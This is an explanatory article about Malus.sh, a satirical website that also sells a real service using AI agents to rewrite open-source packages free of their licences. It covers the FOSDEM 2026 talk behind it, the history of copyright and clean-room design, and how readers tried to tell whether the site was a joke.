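# Malus.sh: the satire of AI and open source that is also a working business

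## What Malus.sh is and who made it

Malus.sh is a satirical website that also sells a working service. It offers to free companies from the licences on open-source software, which is code that programmers publish for anyone to use, change and share. A visitor who uploads a list of open-source packages and pays by card receives new versions written by AI, on terms that don't require crediting the original authors or sharing changes. Software developers Dylan Ayrey and Mike Nolan presented the site in January 2026. They wrote its text in the voice of MalusCorp, a shameless fictional corporation, and many readers have thought the site was only a joke.

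"The Stripe charge will provide you the thing," Nolan told the journalist Emanuel Maiberg for 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* (Stripe processes card payments). The price is about a cent per kilobyte. A real limited liability company takes the money and has made a small profit. Nolan built a working service because he expected open-source developers to shrug off a mere joke.

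The name sounds like "malice" and is Latin for "bad". Malus is the real service and the real company, while MalusCorp exists only on the website. The makers speak sometimes in character and sometimes as themselves. On stage and in the website's copy, Nolan plays a man who wants to get rich by ending open source. To reporters, he speaks as himself, a researcher who worries about the people who write open source software. A quotation from him is hard to interpret without knowing whether he was in character.

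The website's pitch to corporate buyers is "No attribution. No copyleft. No problems." Attribution and copyleft are conditions of open-source licences, and the joke depends on what they require companies to do.

### Open source and its licences

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then usually compile it into a form that only a machine can use. Firms that sell closed software ship only the compiled form, while open-source developers publish the source. Some of them prefer the older name "free software", where "free" refers to the user's freedom, not the price.

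Copyright attaches to a program as soon as somebody writes it, so other people need the author's permission to copy or distribute it, even if the code has been published. A licence gives that permission, with conditions. *Open Source Licenses*, a set of university course notes, explains that the author grants rights of use and the user may have to accept something in return, such as doing without a warranty or sharing any improvements. Somebody who copies the code and ignores the conditions has no permission, and so infringes the copyright. This is why *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a guide from the campaign group Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), treats copyright as a foundation of free software. But somebody who writes a similar program without copying anything needs no permission, so the licence's conditions don't apply to them.

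Permissive licences impose few conditions. The MIT licence, probably the best known, lets a company put the code into a closed product and sell it, provided that it includes the original copyright notice and the licence text, a requirement known as attribution. Most people have seen examples without noticing, in the long page of legal notices at the bottom of a phone's settings menu.

Copyleft licences require more. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, explains in Pluralistic's *The (other) problem with automatic conversion of free software to proprietary software* (2026) that copyright normally restricts reuse, and copyleft uses it to stop people from restricting reuse. For example, a firm might build a modified copy of a program under the GPL, the most famous copyleft licence, into the internet routers it makes. The firm may charge whatever it likes for the routers,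 but it must offer its customers the modified program's source code under the GPL. Any of those customers may change the code or pass it on, even to a competitor of the firm.

Developers choose between the two kinds of licence depending on whether they worry more about too little reuse or the wrong kind of reuse. Asahi Linux, which makes the Linux operating system run on Apple's recent Macs, for years put most of its own code under the permissive MIT licence. It did so to let anyone take the code, including the BSDs, a family of other free operating systems. In November 2026 the project announced that it would move all its code to the GPL after it had spotted somebody using AI to launder a licence, according to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026).

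### Why companies rely on it, and what they dislike

Companies use open-source code because it is free, it already works, and strangers fix its bugs. A programmer who needs to read a date or compress a file does not write that code herself. She adds a package to her program's manifest, a file such as package.json that lists the packages it needs, and her tools download it. Each of these packages is a dependency, and most have dependencies of their own, so a modest application can depend on hundreds of packages written by people its owner has never heard of. Open-source developers like to tell Nolan that 80 or 90 percent of all software applications rely on them, but he told 404 Media that he draws a much gloomier conclusion from that figure than they do.

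Each of those packages has a licence, and somebody at the company has to know what it requires. Large firms buy software that scans their dependencies and flags those with awkward licences, and Ayrey says some pay millions of dollars for it. They also employ people to deal with the communities that write the code. Other firms use the code without meeting the licence terms. Doctorow accuses the television maker Vizio of this, and says such companies wrongly assume nobody will sue.

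The licence that worries corporate lawyers most is the AGPL, a stricter relative of the GPL. It is meant to close a gap that Doctorow describes in Pluralistic. Older copyleft licences require people to share source code only when they give someone a copy of the software. A cloud service doesn't give users a copy. The code behind Google Docs, for example, stays on Google's servers, and users see only the result. A company can therefore build such a service on GPL code and improve that code for years without having to share the source with its users. Under the AGPL, a company that modifies a program and lets people use it over a network must offer those people the modified source.

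For a business that sells access to an online service, that source code may be most of what it has to sell. Even one AGPL package deep in the dependency list can make it unclear how much of the surrounding system the duty to share source covers. Many companies find it simpler to ban AGPL code, although the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences, has approved the AGPL. MalusCorp pretends to court these companies, which want what the code does and would pay to avoid its licence terms.

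### The clean-room method

Copyright protects the way a program is written but not what it does, so engineers found a way to reproduce a program's functions without copying its code. In 1982 Columbia Data Products wanted to sell computers that could run software made for IBM's. To do that, it had to reproduce the functions of IBM's BIOS, the built-in program that starts the machine and lets other software use its hardware. One team examined IBM's BIOS and wrote a specification of what a replacement had to do. A second team, which had never seen IBM's code and so could not copy it, wrote a new BIOS from the specification alone.

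Malus replaces both teams with AI agents, which are language models set to carry out a task. One agent writes the specification and another writes the code, which is then released under a different licence from the original. This is relicensing by rewrite, which critics call licence laundering. The method took human engineers months and cost a lot of money, so few people used it to escape a free licence, but agents can do it in minutes. The agent that writes the code has very likely learned to program from the packages it is supposed never to have seen, and lawyers and developers disagree about whether it can count as the clean team.

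### Dylan Ayrey and Mike Nolan

Ayrey comes from computer security. He is the original author of TruffleHog, a scanner that looks for passwords and access keys that programmers have accidentally left in their code. Ayrey (2021), in *Truffle Security raises $14 million Series A led by a16z*, recalls writing it in 2017, while unemployed and on a friend's couch, to help him collect the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. One of the keys he found and reported was in Netflix's public code, and Netflix later hired him to do security work. In early 2021 he and two co-founders, Dustin Decker and Julian Dunning, left their jobs to work on the scanner full time. Their company, Truffle Security, announced $14 million in venture capital that December. Malus made its debut at FOSDEM, which was the first open-source conference Ayrey had attended. His speaker page there, *Dylan Ayrey* (FOSDEM,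 2026), lists earlier talks at the big hacker conventions Defcon and Black Hat.

He had a personal interest in the subject. TruffleHog is open source under the AGPL, a copyleft licence. Ayrey and Nolan write in *Let's end open source together with this one simple trick*, the announcement of their talk, that they became interested when the database company MongoDB had an AI agent recreate thousands of lines from a copyleft project in 2025 and put the result under Apache, a permissive licence. They don't name the project there, but on stage they identified it as TruffleHog.

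Nolan is part of the open-source community that the website insults. He is a software architect at the United Nations Development Programme, where he builds software for countries' nature and climate programmes. He is also a social scientist who studies the political economy of technology, especially open source: who does the work, who pays for it and who profits. FOSDEM's *Mike Nolan* (2026) mentions recent papers on how layoffs have affected open-source communities. Before the UN he was associate director of Open@RIT, the open-source office of the Rochester Institute of Technology, and his earlier employers include Amazon, the animated-image site GIPHY, UNICEF and the International Rescue Committee. He directs a group called the Federation of Humanitarian Technologists. According to OES's *Mike Nolan*, he joined the board of the Organization for Ethical Source in November 2022. That organization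 wants developers to consider how others use their code and to have some say in it.

Nolan said he had been going to FOSDEM for about ten years and liked it better than any other open-source conference. The website presents him as chief executive of MalusCorp, which proposes to end open source, but he has spent most of his career on the side of open source. Some readers worked out that the site was satire by looking him up.

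### Timeline

The project went from a conference room to the technology press in under three months.

- **31 January 2026.** Ayrey and Nolan gave their talk at FOSDEM, a large annual meeting of open-source developers in Brussels. They had a 50-minute slot on Saturday evening, in the track on law and policy, and they revealed the website near the end.
- **March 2026.** Journalists covered a real case of relicensing by rewrite. Dan Blanchard had used the AI model Claude to rewrite chardet, a widely used library for the programming language Python, and had moved it from the LGPL, a milder copyleft licence, to MIT. Its original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected. With that quarrel fresh in their minds, users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, came across Malus.
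- **12 March 2026.** The developer Simon Willison linked to the site from his widely read blog. Willison (2026), in *MALUS*, called it "brutal satire" and admitted that he had needed a moment to be sure.
- **31 March 2026.** Malus entered a public register of AI incidents and hazards that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, maintains. The entry, OECD's *AI Tools Enable Cloning and Privatization of Open-Source Software, Raising IP Concerns* (2026), has a machine-written summary that treats the service as a threat to intellectual property and to the open-source community.
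- **1 April 2026.** The technology news site Slashdot ran a reader's item on the talk. Slashdot's *AI Can Clone Open-Source Software In Minutes* (2026) described the demonstration as "partly-satirical", which was closer to the truth than most early descriptions.
- **By 22 April 2026.** 404 Media published Maiberg's report, with Nolan's confirmation that the service delivers what it sells. An extract was circulating on 22 April as Slashdot's *AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* (2026).
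- **23 April 2026.** Doctorow answered with his essay in Pluralistic. He took the danger to shared software seriously but thought that Nolan had overstated it, because in his view nobody can own the code that Malus sells.

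## The conference talk that launched it

The idea for the talk came from a quarrel over TruffleHog, Ayrey's scanner for leaked keys. The scanner uses rules, each describing what one company's keys look like and often how to test whether a key still works. One common kind of Amazon key, for example, is the letters AKIA followed by sixteen more capital letters or digits. A good scanner needs hundreds of these rules, and somebody has to work out each one.

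According to Ayrey, MongoDB had an AI tool recreate about 700 of these rules in 2025. Ayrey said MongoDB had also carelessly copied some of the original code, which TruffleHog's AGPL licence does not let anyone reissue on Apache terms. In the abstract of their talk, Ayrey and Nolan add that the tool was Cursor, an AI code editor, and that MongoDB left the prompts in the repository, which holds the project's code and its history.

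### MongoDB's account

Ayrey and Nolan did not name the MongoDB product. It is probably Kingfisher, a scanner for leaked keys that MongoDB released in June 2025 under the Apache licence, with "over 700 rules". This is an inference from the date, the licence and the number of rules, which all fit.

MongoDB gives a different account of Kingfisher's origin. According to its *Introducing Kingfisher* (2025), one of its security engineers started the scanner as a pet project in July 2024 because the existing open-source scanners were slow and raised too many false alarms. The engineer built it on a copy of Nosey Parker, another scanner, whose Apache licence allows that. The announcement mentions TruffleHog only as a slower rival in a speed chart. In the README file that introduces the code, *Kingfisher*, MongoDB credits Nosey Parker and lists "hundreds of new rules" among its own later additions.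 It does not credit TruffleHog or explain how it wrote the new rules.

Both accounts could be true. Nosey Parker would explain the scanning engine, while Ayrey's complaint is about the rules. The number 700 is weak evidence, because any two scanners that look for the same companies' keys need similar rules. Amazon, for example, sets the format of its own keys. Copied lines or the prompts would be much better evidence, but Ayrey spent only a sentence on the copying on stage. MongoDB does not appear to have answered him in public.

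These rules may no longer matter much to new users. In 2026, MongoDB's *Kingfisher v2.0.0* replaced the built-in catalogue with rules from another project, Betterleaks, and filled some gaps with rules from a third. MongoDB said it made the change because the community would benefit from a shared format, and did not mention TruffleHog or licences.

If Ayrey is right about the copied code, the case that inspired a talk on clean-room rewriting was ordinary copying with an AI tool, not a clean-room rewrite, and the copied lines revealed the copying. The talk is about what happens when somebody does the same thing more carefully.

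### Two prompts and a tiny package

Ayrey and Nolan spoke in a room for people who take licences seriously. Other sessions there that day covered the legal basics of free software, the Dutch government's open-source policy, and a lawsuit in which the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces copyleft, is trying to get the source code of Vizio's televisions.

They began with left-pad, a JavaScript package short enough to fit on one slide. It only adds characters to the front of a piece of text until the text reaches a set length. In 2016 its maintainer deliberately deleted it, and software all over the world stopped building because so many other packages depended on it. The pair added that left-pad had no licence at the time, so strictly speaking nobody had permission to distribute it.

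They wanted a replacement that was free of both the maintainer and the licence problem. An AI asked to rewrite code it has been shown may copy a line or two, which could infringe the copyright, so they used two chats. They pasted left-pad into ChatGPT and asked for a detailed specification containing none of the code. The specification was longer than the program. Then they pasted the specification into a fresh chat, asked for an implementation, and got a working left-pad.

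This was the whole method, and all their later rewrites were meant as bigger versions of it. It was about the easiest test possible, because left-pad is tiny and famous, and opening a new chat does not remove anything the model learned in training.

### Copyright from the monks to the Apple II

The next twenty minutes or so were a comic history of copyright, with sound effects for every jump through time. Ayrey told most of it and used it to argue that copyright law developed when copying and rewriting were slow.

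For thousands of years, Ayrey said, copying a book took almost as much labour as producing the original, so nobody needed a law against it. Printing changed that, but at first only for kings and churches, who owned the few presses. By the 1700s there were thousands of presses in private hands, and publishers were reprinting each other's books. He brought a pirated book from 1708 to show the audience. Britain's Parliament responded in 1710 with the Statute of Anne, the first copyright law, which gave authors control over who could print their work.

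Ayrey described the statute as an economic tool meant to break the publishers' monopolies and encourage people to write. He said it did not work very well, since authors mostly sold their new rights to the same publishers for about what they had been getting for the manuscript. Later in the century, the French treated copyright as a moral right that an author earned by doing the work. Ayrey asked the audience whether they thought of an open source licence as something that maintainers deserved or as a way to get more people to write code.

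The answer affects how bad an AI rewrite looks. On the moral view, the maintainer has lost something even if all the software still works and is still free, while the harm on the economic view depends on whether people keep writing open-source software afterwards.

He then discussed *Baker v. Selden*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1879. Charles Selden had published a book that explained a new system of bookkeeping and included blank forms for using it. Baker published his own forms for much the same system. Selden's widow sued and lost, because copyright covered Selden's explanation of the system but not the system itself. Ayrey guessed that Baker had taken a year or more to study the system, put it into his own words and get it printed.

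Ayrey and Nolan had given the same book to an AI, which rewrote it in seconds. They had the new version on sale at Amazon within about ten minutes, most of which they spent arguing about the cover. Ayrey asked whether the judges would have ruled the same way if Baker could have done that. The demonstration shows the speed well, but it carried no legal risk, because Selden's copyright ran out long ago and anybody may now sell his book word for word.

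The talk also covered Victor Hugo, who was furious that printers in Brussels reprinted his novels and sent them back to France. Cases like his led to the Berne Convention of 1886, which made copyright international. Ayrey sang a few lines as Hugo's hero Jean Valjean and explained that an AI had written the lyrics from the novel, because the musical is still in copyright.

Ayrey turned to software with the US Copyright Act of 1976, which made copyright automatic. He pointed out that this was a nuisance for programmers at places like MIT who had been giving their work away, because they now needed a licence, and perhaps a lawyer, to keep doing so. His example was Spacewar, an early video game from MIT. He said an AI had taken about three seconds to rebuild it for a web browser, and he showed himself playing it.

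The hardest thing they tried to copy was the built-in software of the Apple II, a home computer of the late 1970s. A company called Franklin had copied it in the early 1980s and argued in court that copyright did not cover compiled code, since a machine had produced it. Franklin lost. According to Ayrey, it then spent almost four years on a clean-room version and ran out of money. He and Nolan made their own clean-room version in about an hour. It ran on an emulator, a program that imitates the machine's hardware, and accepted commands. Ayrey was "honestly surprised that this worked at all".

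### The engineer who did it by hand

The history ended with Phoenix Technologies, the best-known clean-room company. Phoenix sold computer makers a BIOS that worked like IBM's. One of its engineers, whom the speakers called Dave, wrote the specification from IBM's version, and a colleague wrote the code. The work took months. The speakers said they had heard that the line between what Dave could and couldn't tell his colleague had blurred a little.

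They had found Dave and interviewed him on film, and had shown him some of their AI rewrites. Dave thought it was wrong to copy a product and make the original investment worthless. They told him that this sounded a lot like what he had done at Phoenix. He defended it by saying that Phoenix had put in its own work, though perhaps not as much as IBM. When they asked about a machine that does all that work in seconds, he seemed to have no real answer in the clip they played.

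This exchange is central to the talk's argument. Dave's feeling that he had earned his copy is common, and it depends on the months of work he put in. An AI rewrite produces the same result without that work. Nolan was wrong to claim that Baker had won his case for the reason Dave gave. The Supreme Court relied on the difference between an idea and its expression, and Baker's effort did not decide the matter. But the talk's practical point, that easy rewriting removes the old deterrent, doesn't depend on the court's reasoning. One of the pair called language models a "perfect Baker versus Selden machine" because they constantly re-express ideas.

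### How Nolan talked himself into it

The two had mostly shared the narration until Ayrey asked whether any of this was ethical, even if it was legal. Nolan told him that was the wrong question and that the right one was "can we get rich off of this?"

From here on they were playing characters, so their lines are not evidence of what either man believes. Ayrey played the conscience, and Nolan played a disillusioned advocate of open source who had decided to sell it off. The roles reversed their real careers. Ayrey, who founded a venture-backed company, defended the volunteers, while Nolan, who has spent years studying how those volunteers are treated, explained why a company should want to be rid of them.

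Nolan made his case with a list of disasters, all of them real:

- **Log4j, 2021.** This logging library sits inside a huge amount of software written in Java. A flaw let attackers take over a machine by getting it to log a specially written line of text. Nolan asked the audience to imagine an engineer whose pager goes off just as he is about to carve the Christmas ham.
- **colors.js and faker.js, 2022.** Their maintainer put infinite loops into his own packages to protest against large firms that used them and paid him nothing. He broke an Amazon developer tool, among other things.
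- **node-ipc, 2022.** Its maintainer added code that wiped files on computers with Russian or Belarusian addresses, as a protest against the invasion of Ukraine.
- **Shai-Hulud 2.0, 2025.** This worm spread through hundreds of JavaScript packages by taking over their developers' accounts. Nolan's imaginary victim here was a maintainer at a friend's wedding, getting angry emails about a package that earned him nothing.
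- **FFmpeg.** Google used AI to find security flaws in this video software and reported a batch of them to its maintainers, who get little or no pay for the work. One flaw affected only a format from a single video game that was decades old. Nolan said people harassed the maintainers until they fixed it anyway.

For most of these, Nolan announced that he had clean-roomed the package, and so "we don't have to worry about it anymore". A rewrite would probably remove dangerous code that a maintainer had hidden, if whoever wrote the specification noticed the code and left it out. But Log4j's flaw came from a feature that worked as its designers intended, in which the library looked up addresses that it found in the text it was logging. A faithful specification of Log4j could easily include that feature, and then the rewrite would have the same flaw.

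Nolan also promised packages that were "100% CVE-free". A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of known security flaws. Code that an AI has just written for one customer has no entries because nobody has checked it for flaws yet.

The list mixes two kinds of complaint, and Nolan's sales pitch depends on the audience not separating them. Companies complain that they rely on strangers who might vanish, make mistakes or turn on them, while maintainers complain that companies demand urgent work for nothing. A rewriting service offers something to the companies, but it would stop the angry emails to maintainers only by leaving them with no users. When Ayrey objected that Nolan was just "airing open-source grievances", Nolan replied that there was a deeper problem and that he had a deeper solution.

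### The reveal

Nolan's proposed solution was to rewrite every package on a company's list of dependencies at once and supply the replacements for a fee. He pitched this to Ayrey as "a company guy" who was already telling his staff to use AI agents. When Ayrey called it exploitative, Nolan answered that "if we don't do it, someone else will", and that real companies were already discussing it.

Ayrey objected that a full list of packages was far beyond the few they had done. Nolan then brought up MongoDB and reminded Ayrey that the talk had been his idea. He said he had got the whole thing working. Anyone in the room could go to malus.sh, upload a package.json file and pay.

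Ayrey acted horrified. He had thought they were building a proof of concept, and now he learned that Nolan had connected it to Stripe. It is hard to tell from the performance how much of his surprise was genuine, but 404 Media later confirmed that the payment page was real.

He asked Nolan how a man who had left Amazon ten years earlier to do poorly paid work for open source and humanitarian groups could do this. In the reply people remember from the talk, Nolan said he thought "open source lost" and he was tired of being on the losing side, so he might as well make a little money while AI burned it down. The reply was scripted, but it works as a joke because somebody in his position could believably say it.

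When asked why he chose FOSDEM, Nolan said he had done some market research and that the room contained the lawyers of many future customers.

Ayrey said he had to stop Nolan. Nolan asked what tools or system he could possibly use, and Ayrey could only say how much he wanted to slap him. For forty years the answer would have been the licence, which relies on copyright. But the first half of the talk had been an argument that an AI rewrite gets around copyright, so Ayrey's character had no way to stop him.

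### The turkey

After the quarrel, the audience heard a story about a turkey. People feed the turkey every day, and with each meal it grows more certain that they are friendly and will keep feeding it. On the Wednesday before Thanksgiving, they kill it. The words come from *The Black Swan*, Nassim Nicholas Taleb's 2007 book about rare events, but the philosopher Bertrand Russell had earlier told the story about a chicken.

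The story is about the limits of learning from experience. The turkey reasons sensibly and grows more confident as it gains evidence each day, so it is most confident on the day it is in most danger. It doesn't know that its evidence comes from a period when the farmer wanted it alive.

The turkey most obviously stands for open-source developers. They have decades of evidence that companies need their code and that the licences mostly hold, but all of it comes from a time when rewriting a package cost more than putting up with its licence. If the cost of rewriting falls to almost nothing, developers can infer little from that evidence about what companies will do next. Companies may well have seemed friendly to open source only because they had no cheaper option.

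The story cannot show that this is about to happen. A turkey on a farm that keeps turkeys as pets would have the same evidence and would be right. To judge whether it will happen, developers would have to look at what has changed, such as how well an AI can replace the packages companies depend on.

### What the abstract promised

The written abstract is more sober than the talk. In it, Ayrey and Nolan promise to demonstrate clean-room rewriting on a large scale and explore "what it means for community". They write about moving projects to more permissive licences, whereas on stage Nolan was selling private replacements to companies. They do not mention a website, a price or any wish to get rich.

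The abstract is bolder than the performance in two respects. It defines clean-room design as a way to relicense software "without infringing any of the copyrights", as if that were settled, while on stage Ayrey kept asking whether the courts would agree. And it asserts that AI agents can already recreate 90 percent of the open-source supply chain in seconds. The demonstrations on stage were these:

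| Original | Time they gave | What the audience got |
|---|---|---|
| left-pad | Two prompts | The specification and the new code |
| Selden's bookkeeping book | Seconds to rewrite, ten minutes to publish | A book on sale at Amazon |
| Spacewar | About three seconds | A recording of Ayrey playing it |
| Apple II software | About an hour | Commands running in an emulator |
| Log4j, node-ipc, colors.js, faker.js | None | Nolan's word that he had rewritten them |

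These examples show that the method can work on very different things and was already fast in January 2026, but they don't establish the 90 percent figure. Ayrey and Nolan did not explain how they had counted, or what a rewrite had to do to pass. Whether the figure refers to packages or to code matters, because many JavaScript packages are nearly as small as left-pad. An AI might manage nine packages in ten and still fail on the large ones that companies would find hardest to replace. The Apple II, the largest program for which they gave a time, took an hour, not seconds.

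Some of the press coverage was less careful than the talk. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that the two had shown how AI can reproduce "entire open-source projects" in versions that appear to work and to be legally distinct. The audience had seen this done with left-pad, a small package, but had only heard a man playing a salesman claim it for Log4j.

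## How the website's satire works and why readers were unsure

At FOSDEM, Nolan played a salesman while Ayrey acted horrified, so the audience knew the pitch was satire. On the website, MalusCorp addresses corporate customers and praises itself, and nobody objects. Readers who haven't seen the talk have only the wording to judge by, and much of it could come from an ordinary software company.

The top of the page is the most ordinary part, and the jokes get broader further down. The headline, "Clean Room as a Service", is modeled on "software as a service", the industry's usual term for programs that customers rent online. This part also promises "corporate-friendly licensing" and has a button for uploading a manifest.

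### The sales copy

Companies that want to escape a licence usually talk about risk or paperwork. MalusCorp starts that way too, by asking whether the customer's lawyers are tired of the attribution clause. It then argues, as a real company would not in public, that the maintainers worked for free, so "why should they get credit?" The reasoning is backwards, since credit is often the only thing an unpaid maintainer gets. In another line that 404 Media picked out, MalusCorp explains why nobody should have to contribute improvements: "Your shareholders didn't invest in your company so you could help strangers." This line is less obviously a joke, because a finance director might say much the same in a budget meeting, though without mentioning strangers.

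MalusCorp also borrows the vocabulary of the people it wants to replace. Free-software advocates talk about the user's freedom, and MalusCorp sells "liberation", meaning that a company no longer has to credit or share anything. It offers a Total Liberation package, and its customers hold "active liberation contracts". The new code comes under the MalusCorp-0 License, which imposes no conditions on the buyer. The name resembles 0BSD, a real licence that doesn't require credit either, so a programmer could miss the joke.

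The satire is harder to miss in the customer testimonials. Chad Stockholder, engineering director of Profit First LLC, says he used to feel guilty about not crediting maintainers, until he remembered that "guilt doesn't show up on quarterly reports". Patricia Bottomline, vice president of legal at MegaSoft Industries, says she paid $50,000 to avoid $4 million in compliance costs. Her board was thrilled and the maintainers were not, "but who cares?" Marcus Wellington III says he was chief technology officer of Definitely Real Corp when 847 AGPL dependencies held up its sale. MalusCorp replaced them all in three weeks, and the deal closed at $2.3 billion.

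Wellington's name and employer are silly, but his story is believable. Lawyers check a software company's dependencies before anyone buys it, and AGPL code can delay the sale or lower the price. His testimonial would make a decent advertisement if the names were different and the number were smaller.

The legal promises are even sillier. If a rewritten package turns out to infringe, MalusCorp will refund the price and "relocate our corporate headquarters to international waters". According to a footnote, this has never happened because it legally cannot. MalusCorp also offers full indemnification, meaning it would cover a customer's losses in a lawsuit, with money from an offshore subsidiary "in a jurisdiction that doesn't recognize software copyright".

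One Hacker News user analyzed that offer as if it were a real contract and concluded that the customer would carry all the risk. The original developers would sue the customer for using the code, and the customer would then have to recover the money from an offshore company that had no assets and could dissolve itself as soon as the case began. The analysis is right, and it also explains why the line is funny, since being based in a country without software copyright would protect MalusCorp but not a customer sued in the United States.

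MalusCorp also insists too much. It calls its process "deliberately, provably, almost tediously legal" and says it keeps "audit logs that definitely exist", which it will show to courts in select jurisdictions. The word "definitely" makes the logs sound doubtful, since a company with real logs would not need it. The joke has a serious point, because a clean-room defence depends heavily on records of who saw the original code, and MalusCorp's customers have to take those records on trust.

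In the fine print, MalusCorp disclaims responsibility for "late-night guilt spirals". It also admits that buyers get no more of a warranty than open source gives them, "except that we charge for it". This is probably the cleverest joke on the site, because elsewhere MalusCorp calls it a structural risk that open-source authors owe their users nothing, neither patches nor stability.

A blogger who took the site seriously objected in *GPL Violation as a Service* (2026) that closed software does not automatically come with guaranteed maintenance, and that an online service can change or disappear at any time. The objection is sound, but MalusCorp had already conceded it in the site's fine print.

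The name is a weaker clue to the satire than it seems. On Hacker News, one user who knew some Latin thought that anybody who missed the joke had read only the headline or was an AI. But real technology companies also choose sinister names. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, is named after the seeing stones in *The Lord of the Rings*, one of which the villain uses to deceive people. A visitor who only sees "malus.sh" on a screen may also not think of "malice".

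### "Thank You for Your Service"

The longest joke on the site is a letter to open-source developers, which Nolan signs as chief executive. Its title, "Thank You for Your Service", is what Americans say to soldiers. The phrase is polite, takes no effort to say, and tends to end the conversation. Here it sounds like thanks to someone who is being retired against their wishes.

Nolan thanks the developers for thousands of unpaid hours, from which he says Fortune 500 companies have made trillions of dollars. He says they have been "so unreasonably, almost suspiciously generous" that the world economy runs on software that nobody technically owns, under licences that nobody reads. He calls this a miracle of human cooperation, but also "from a fiduciary standpoint, completely insane", meaning from the standpoint of someone with a legal duty to look after other people's interests, usually their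 money.

The first target is the companies. Nolan compares what they earned with what the developers were paid, and offers only his thanks on the companies' behalf. He praises the companies for prudence and never accuses them of anything, so the reader has to notice that the behaviour he describes is taking from volunteers and giving nothing back.

The second target is the developers themselves, whom the letter criticises more harshly than its flattery suggests. Many of them believe in an unwritten social contract under which they publish their code and the companies that use it give credit, send back fixes and generally behave well. In Nolan's version, a generation of developers believed that sharing was its own reward and were "comprehensively proven right about the sharing and wrong about the reward". Companies did take the code, as the developers had hoped, but a company can fully comply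 with the MIT licence by reproducing a notice that nobody reads. The developers wrote or chose those terms, and many took the spread of their software as a sign that companies were honouring the unwritten contract.

Nolan writes that open source worked because copyright, which he calls "the immune system", made the licences enforceable. He says MalusCorp's machines bypass that protection. If he is right, the developers mistook the companies' legal caution for goodwill.

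Nolan's description is exaggerated. A Hacker News user objected that many maintainers are paid, perhaps most of those on the critical projects, and that most developers read the short licences. Companies employ many of the people who work on Linux, for example. Nolan's description fits small packages like left-pad much better than Linux.

In the letter, MalusCorp concedes that its service will probably ruin open source, an admission no marketing department would allow. Techstrong's *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source Into the Public Domain* quotes the reasoning. Licences give people a reason to contribute by promising credit or a share in later improvements. If an AI can trivially get around the licences, that reason disappears. People then stop contributing to projects that anybody can copy without attribution, and the commons, the stock of shared code that everybody draws on, "will wither".

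This is absurd as a business plan, because MalusCorp can only rewrite packages that other people have written. It predicts the end of its own supply and keeps selling anyway. The passage mocks companies that would do the same for good quarterly results. It is also the most straightforward argument on the site, and an open-source advocate could publish it as a warning if the company's name were removed.

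But the letter's prediction that no one will contribute is too strong. People also write open-source software because they enjoy it or need the program themselves, and a developer who finds sharing rewarding in itself has no reason to stop. Others would stop, such as the Hacker News user who publishes under the AGPL and promised to take all their code offline forever if anyone moved it to the MIT license.

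### What was real

The site mixes fact and fiction without labelling either.

| | On the website | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Company | MalusCorp International Holdings Ltd. | A limited liability company with a bank account |
| Clients | Profit First LLC, MegaSoft Industries, Definitely Real Corp | Invented, though real people have placed small orders |
| Price | $50,000 for Total Liberation, according to a client | About a cent per kilobyte |
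| Guarantee | A refund, and a move to international waters | A joke, and the fine print excludes any warranty |
| Indemnity | Paid by an offshore subsidiary | No sign that the subsidiary exists |
| Payment page | Card payment through Stripe | It works and charges the card |
| Accepted files | Lists of JavaScript, Python or Rust packages | Only JavaScript's package.json, when a user tried it in March 2026 |
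| Products | A menu that includes "Emergency AGPL Removal" | Many of the site's links led nowhere |

The user who tested the file types had wanted to upload a Python dependency list containing chardet. Dan Blanchard had just relicensed that library with Claude's help, and the user wanted to take it from him in turn. The site refused the file, but it accepted a package.json, quoted a price and showed a Stripe payment page.

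Most of the funny parts of the site are false, but ordinary features such as the upload button and the checkout are mostly real. Readers who looked for jokes to decide whether Malus was genuine could therefore recognize the satire and wrongly conclude that the service was fake.

### How readers classed it

Some readers mistook MalusCorp for a sincere company, while others recognized the satire but wrongly assumed that the company had nothing to sell.

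Some Hacker News users at first took the site's pitch seriously or weren't sure whether to. One said they fumed and felt their blood pressure rise as they scanned the page, then felt relieved when they reached the quotation from Chad Stockholder. Another read as far as the opening line about liberation and went back to the comments to find out whether the site was real. Several others worked it out from the footer. A few took the offer at face value and liked it.

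People who knew the subject well were also unsure. Willison called the site "too on-the-nose", meaning it matched too exactly what he would expect such a company to say. Blanchard, who had more reason than most to recognise a joke about relicensing by rewrite, told 404 Media that he hadn't been sure at first because somebody would probably build a real version eventually. The presenter of *This can't be real*, a video about the site, reads out the slogan about attribution and copyleft and says he had thought it was satire.

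The blog post *GPL Violation as a Service* first suspects sarcasm, then concludes that the site is serious and spends most of its length arguing against it. It ends by hoping that Malus is a joke after all and asking readers not to use it in case it isn't. A later update reports confirmation that the site is satire, meant to highlight how certain companies think. On the social network Lemmy, ramble81 also shared the pitch at face value, then added the note "Consensus is this is satire". Both corrections were true, but neither mentioned that the checkout worked.

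It is hard to tell how many people missed the joke. 404 Media wrote that Hacker News soon saw it, but Techstrong found a viewer in the FOSDEM chat who said that nearly everyone he had shown the site to had failed to realise it was satire. Both reports may be right. Somebody on Hacker News had posted a note telling people who had only skimmed the site that it was satire, while the people the chat viewer showed it to may have had only the link. Neither report counted how many people were fooled, and people who were briefly fooled are probably more likely to comment than those who got the joke at once.

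Techstrong itself made the second mistake. It described Malus as a mock website for a fake service, praised the "fabricated" technical explanation, and treated the idea as worth discussing even though it believed there was no working implementation. It also invited readers to laugh at the $13.78 price of a rewritten Lodash, a popular JavaScript library. At a cent per kilobyte, that buys about 1.4 megabytes, roughly Lodash's size on disk, so the figure was probably a real quote from a service that would have charged it.

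Some reports recognized that Malus is both satire and a working business. Tangermann's Futurism article, *Devious New AI Tool “Clones” Software*, calls it a tongue-in-cheek jab and also a real product with paying customers. But the headline presents Malus as simply sinister, so people who saw only the headline would have learned about the product and missed the satire. PC Gamer told its readers that they could pay a small fee for the service, and judged from the talk that the project was "a little tongue-in-cheek" and meant as a warning. That report and Slashdot's both came out on April Fools' Day, which probably added to readers' uncertainty.

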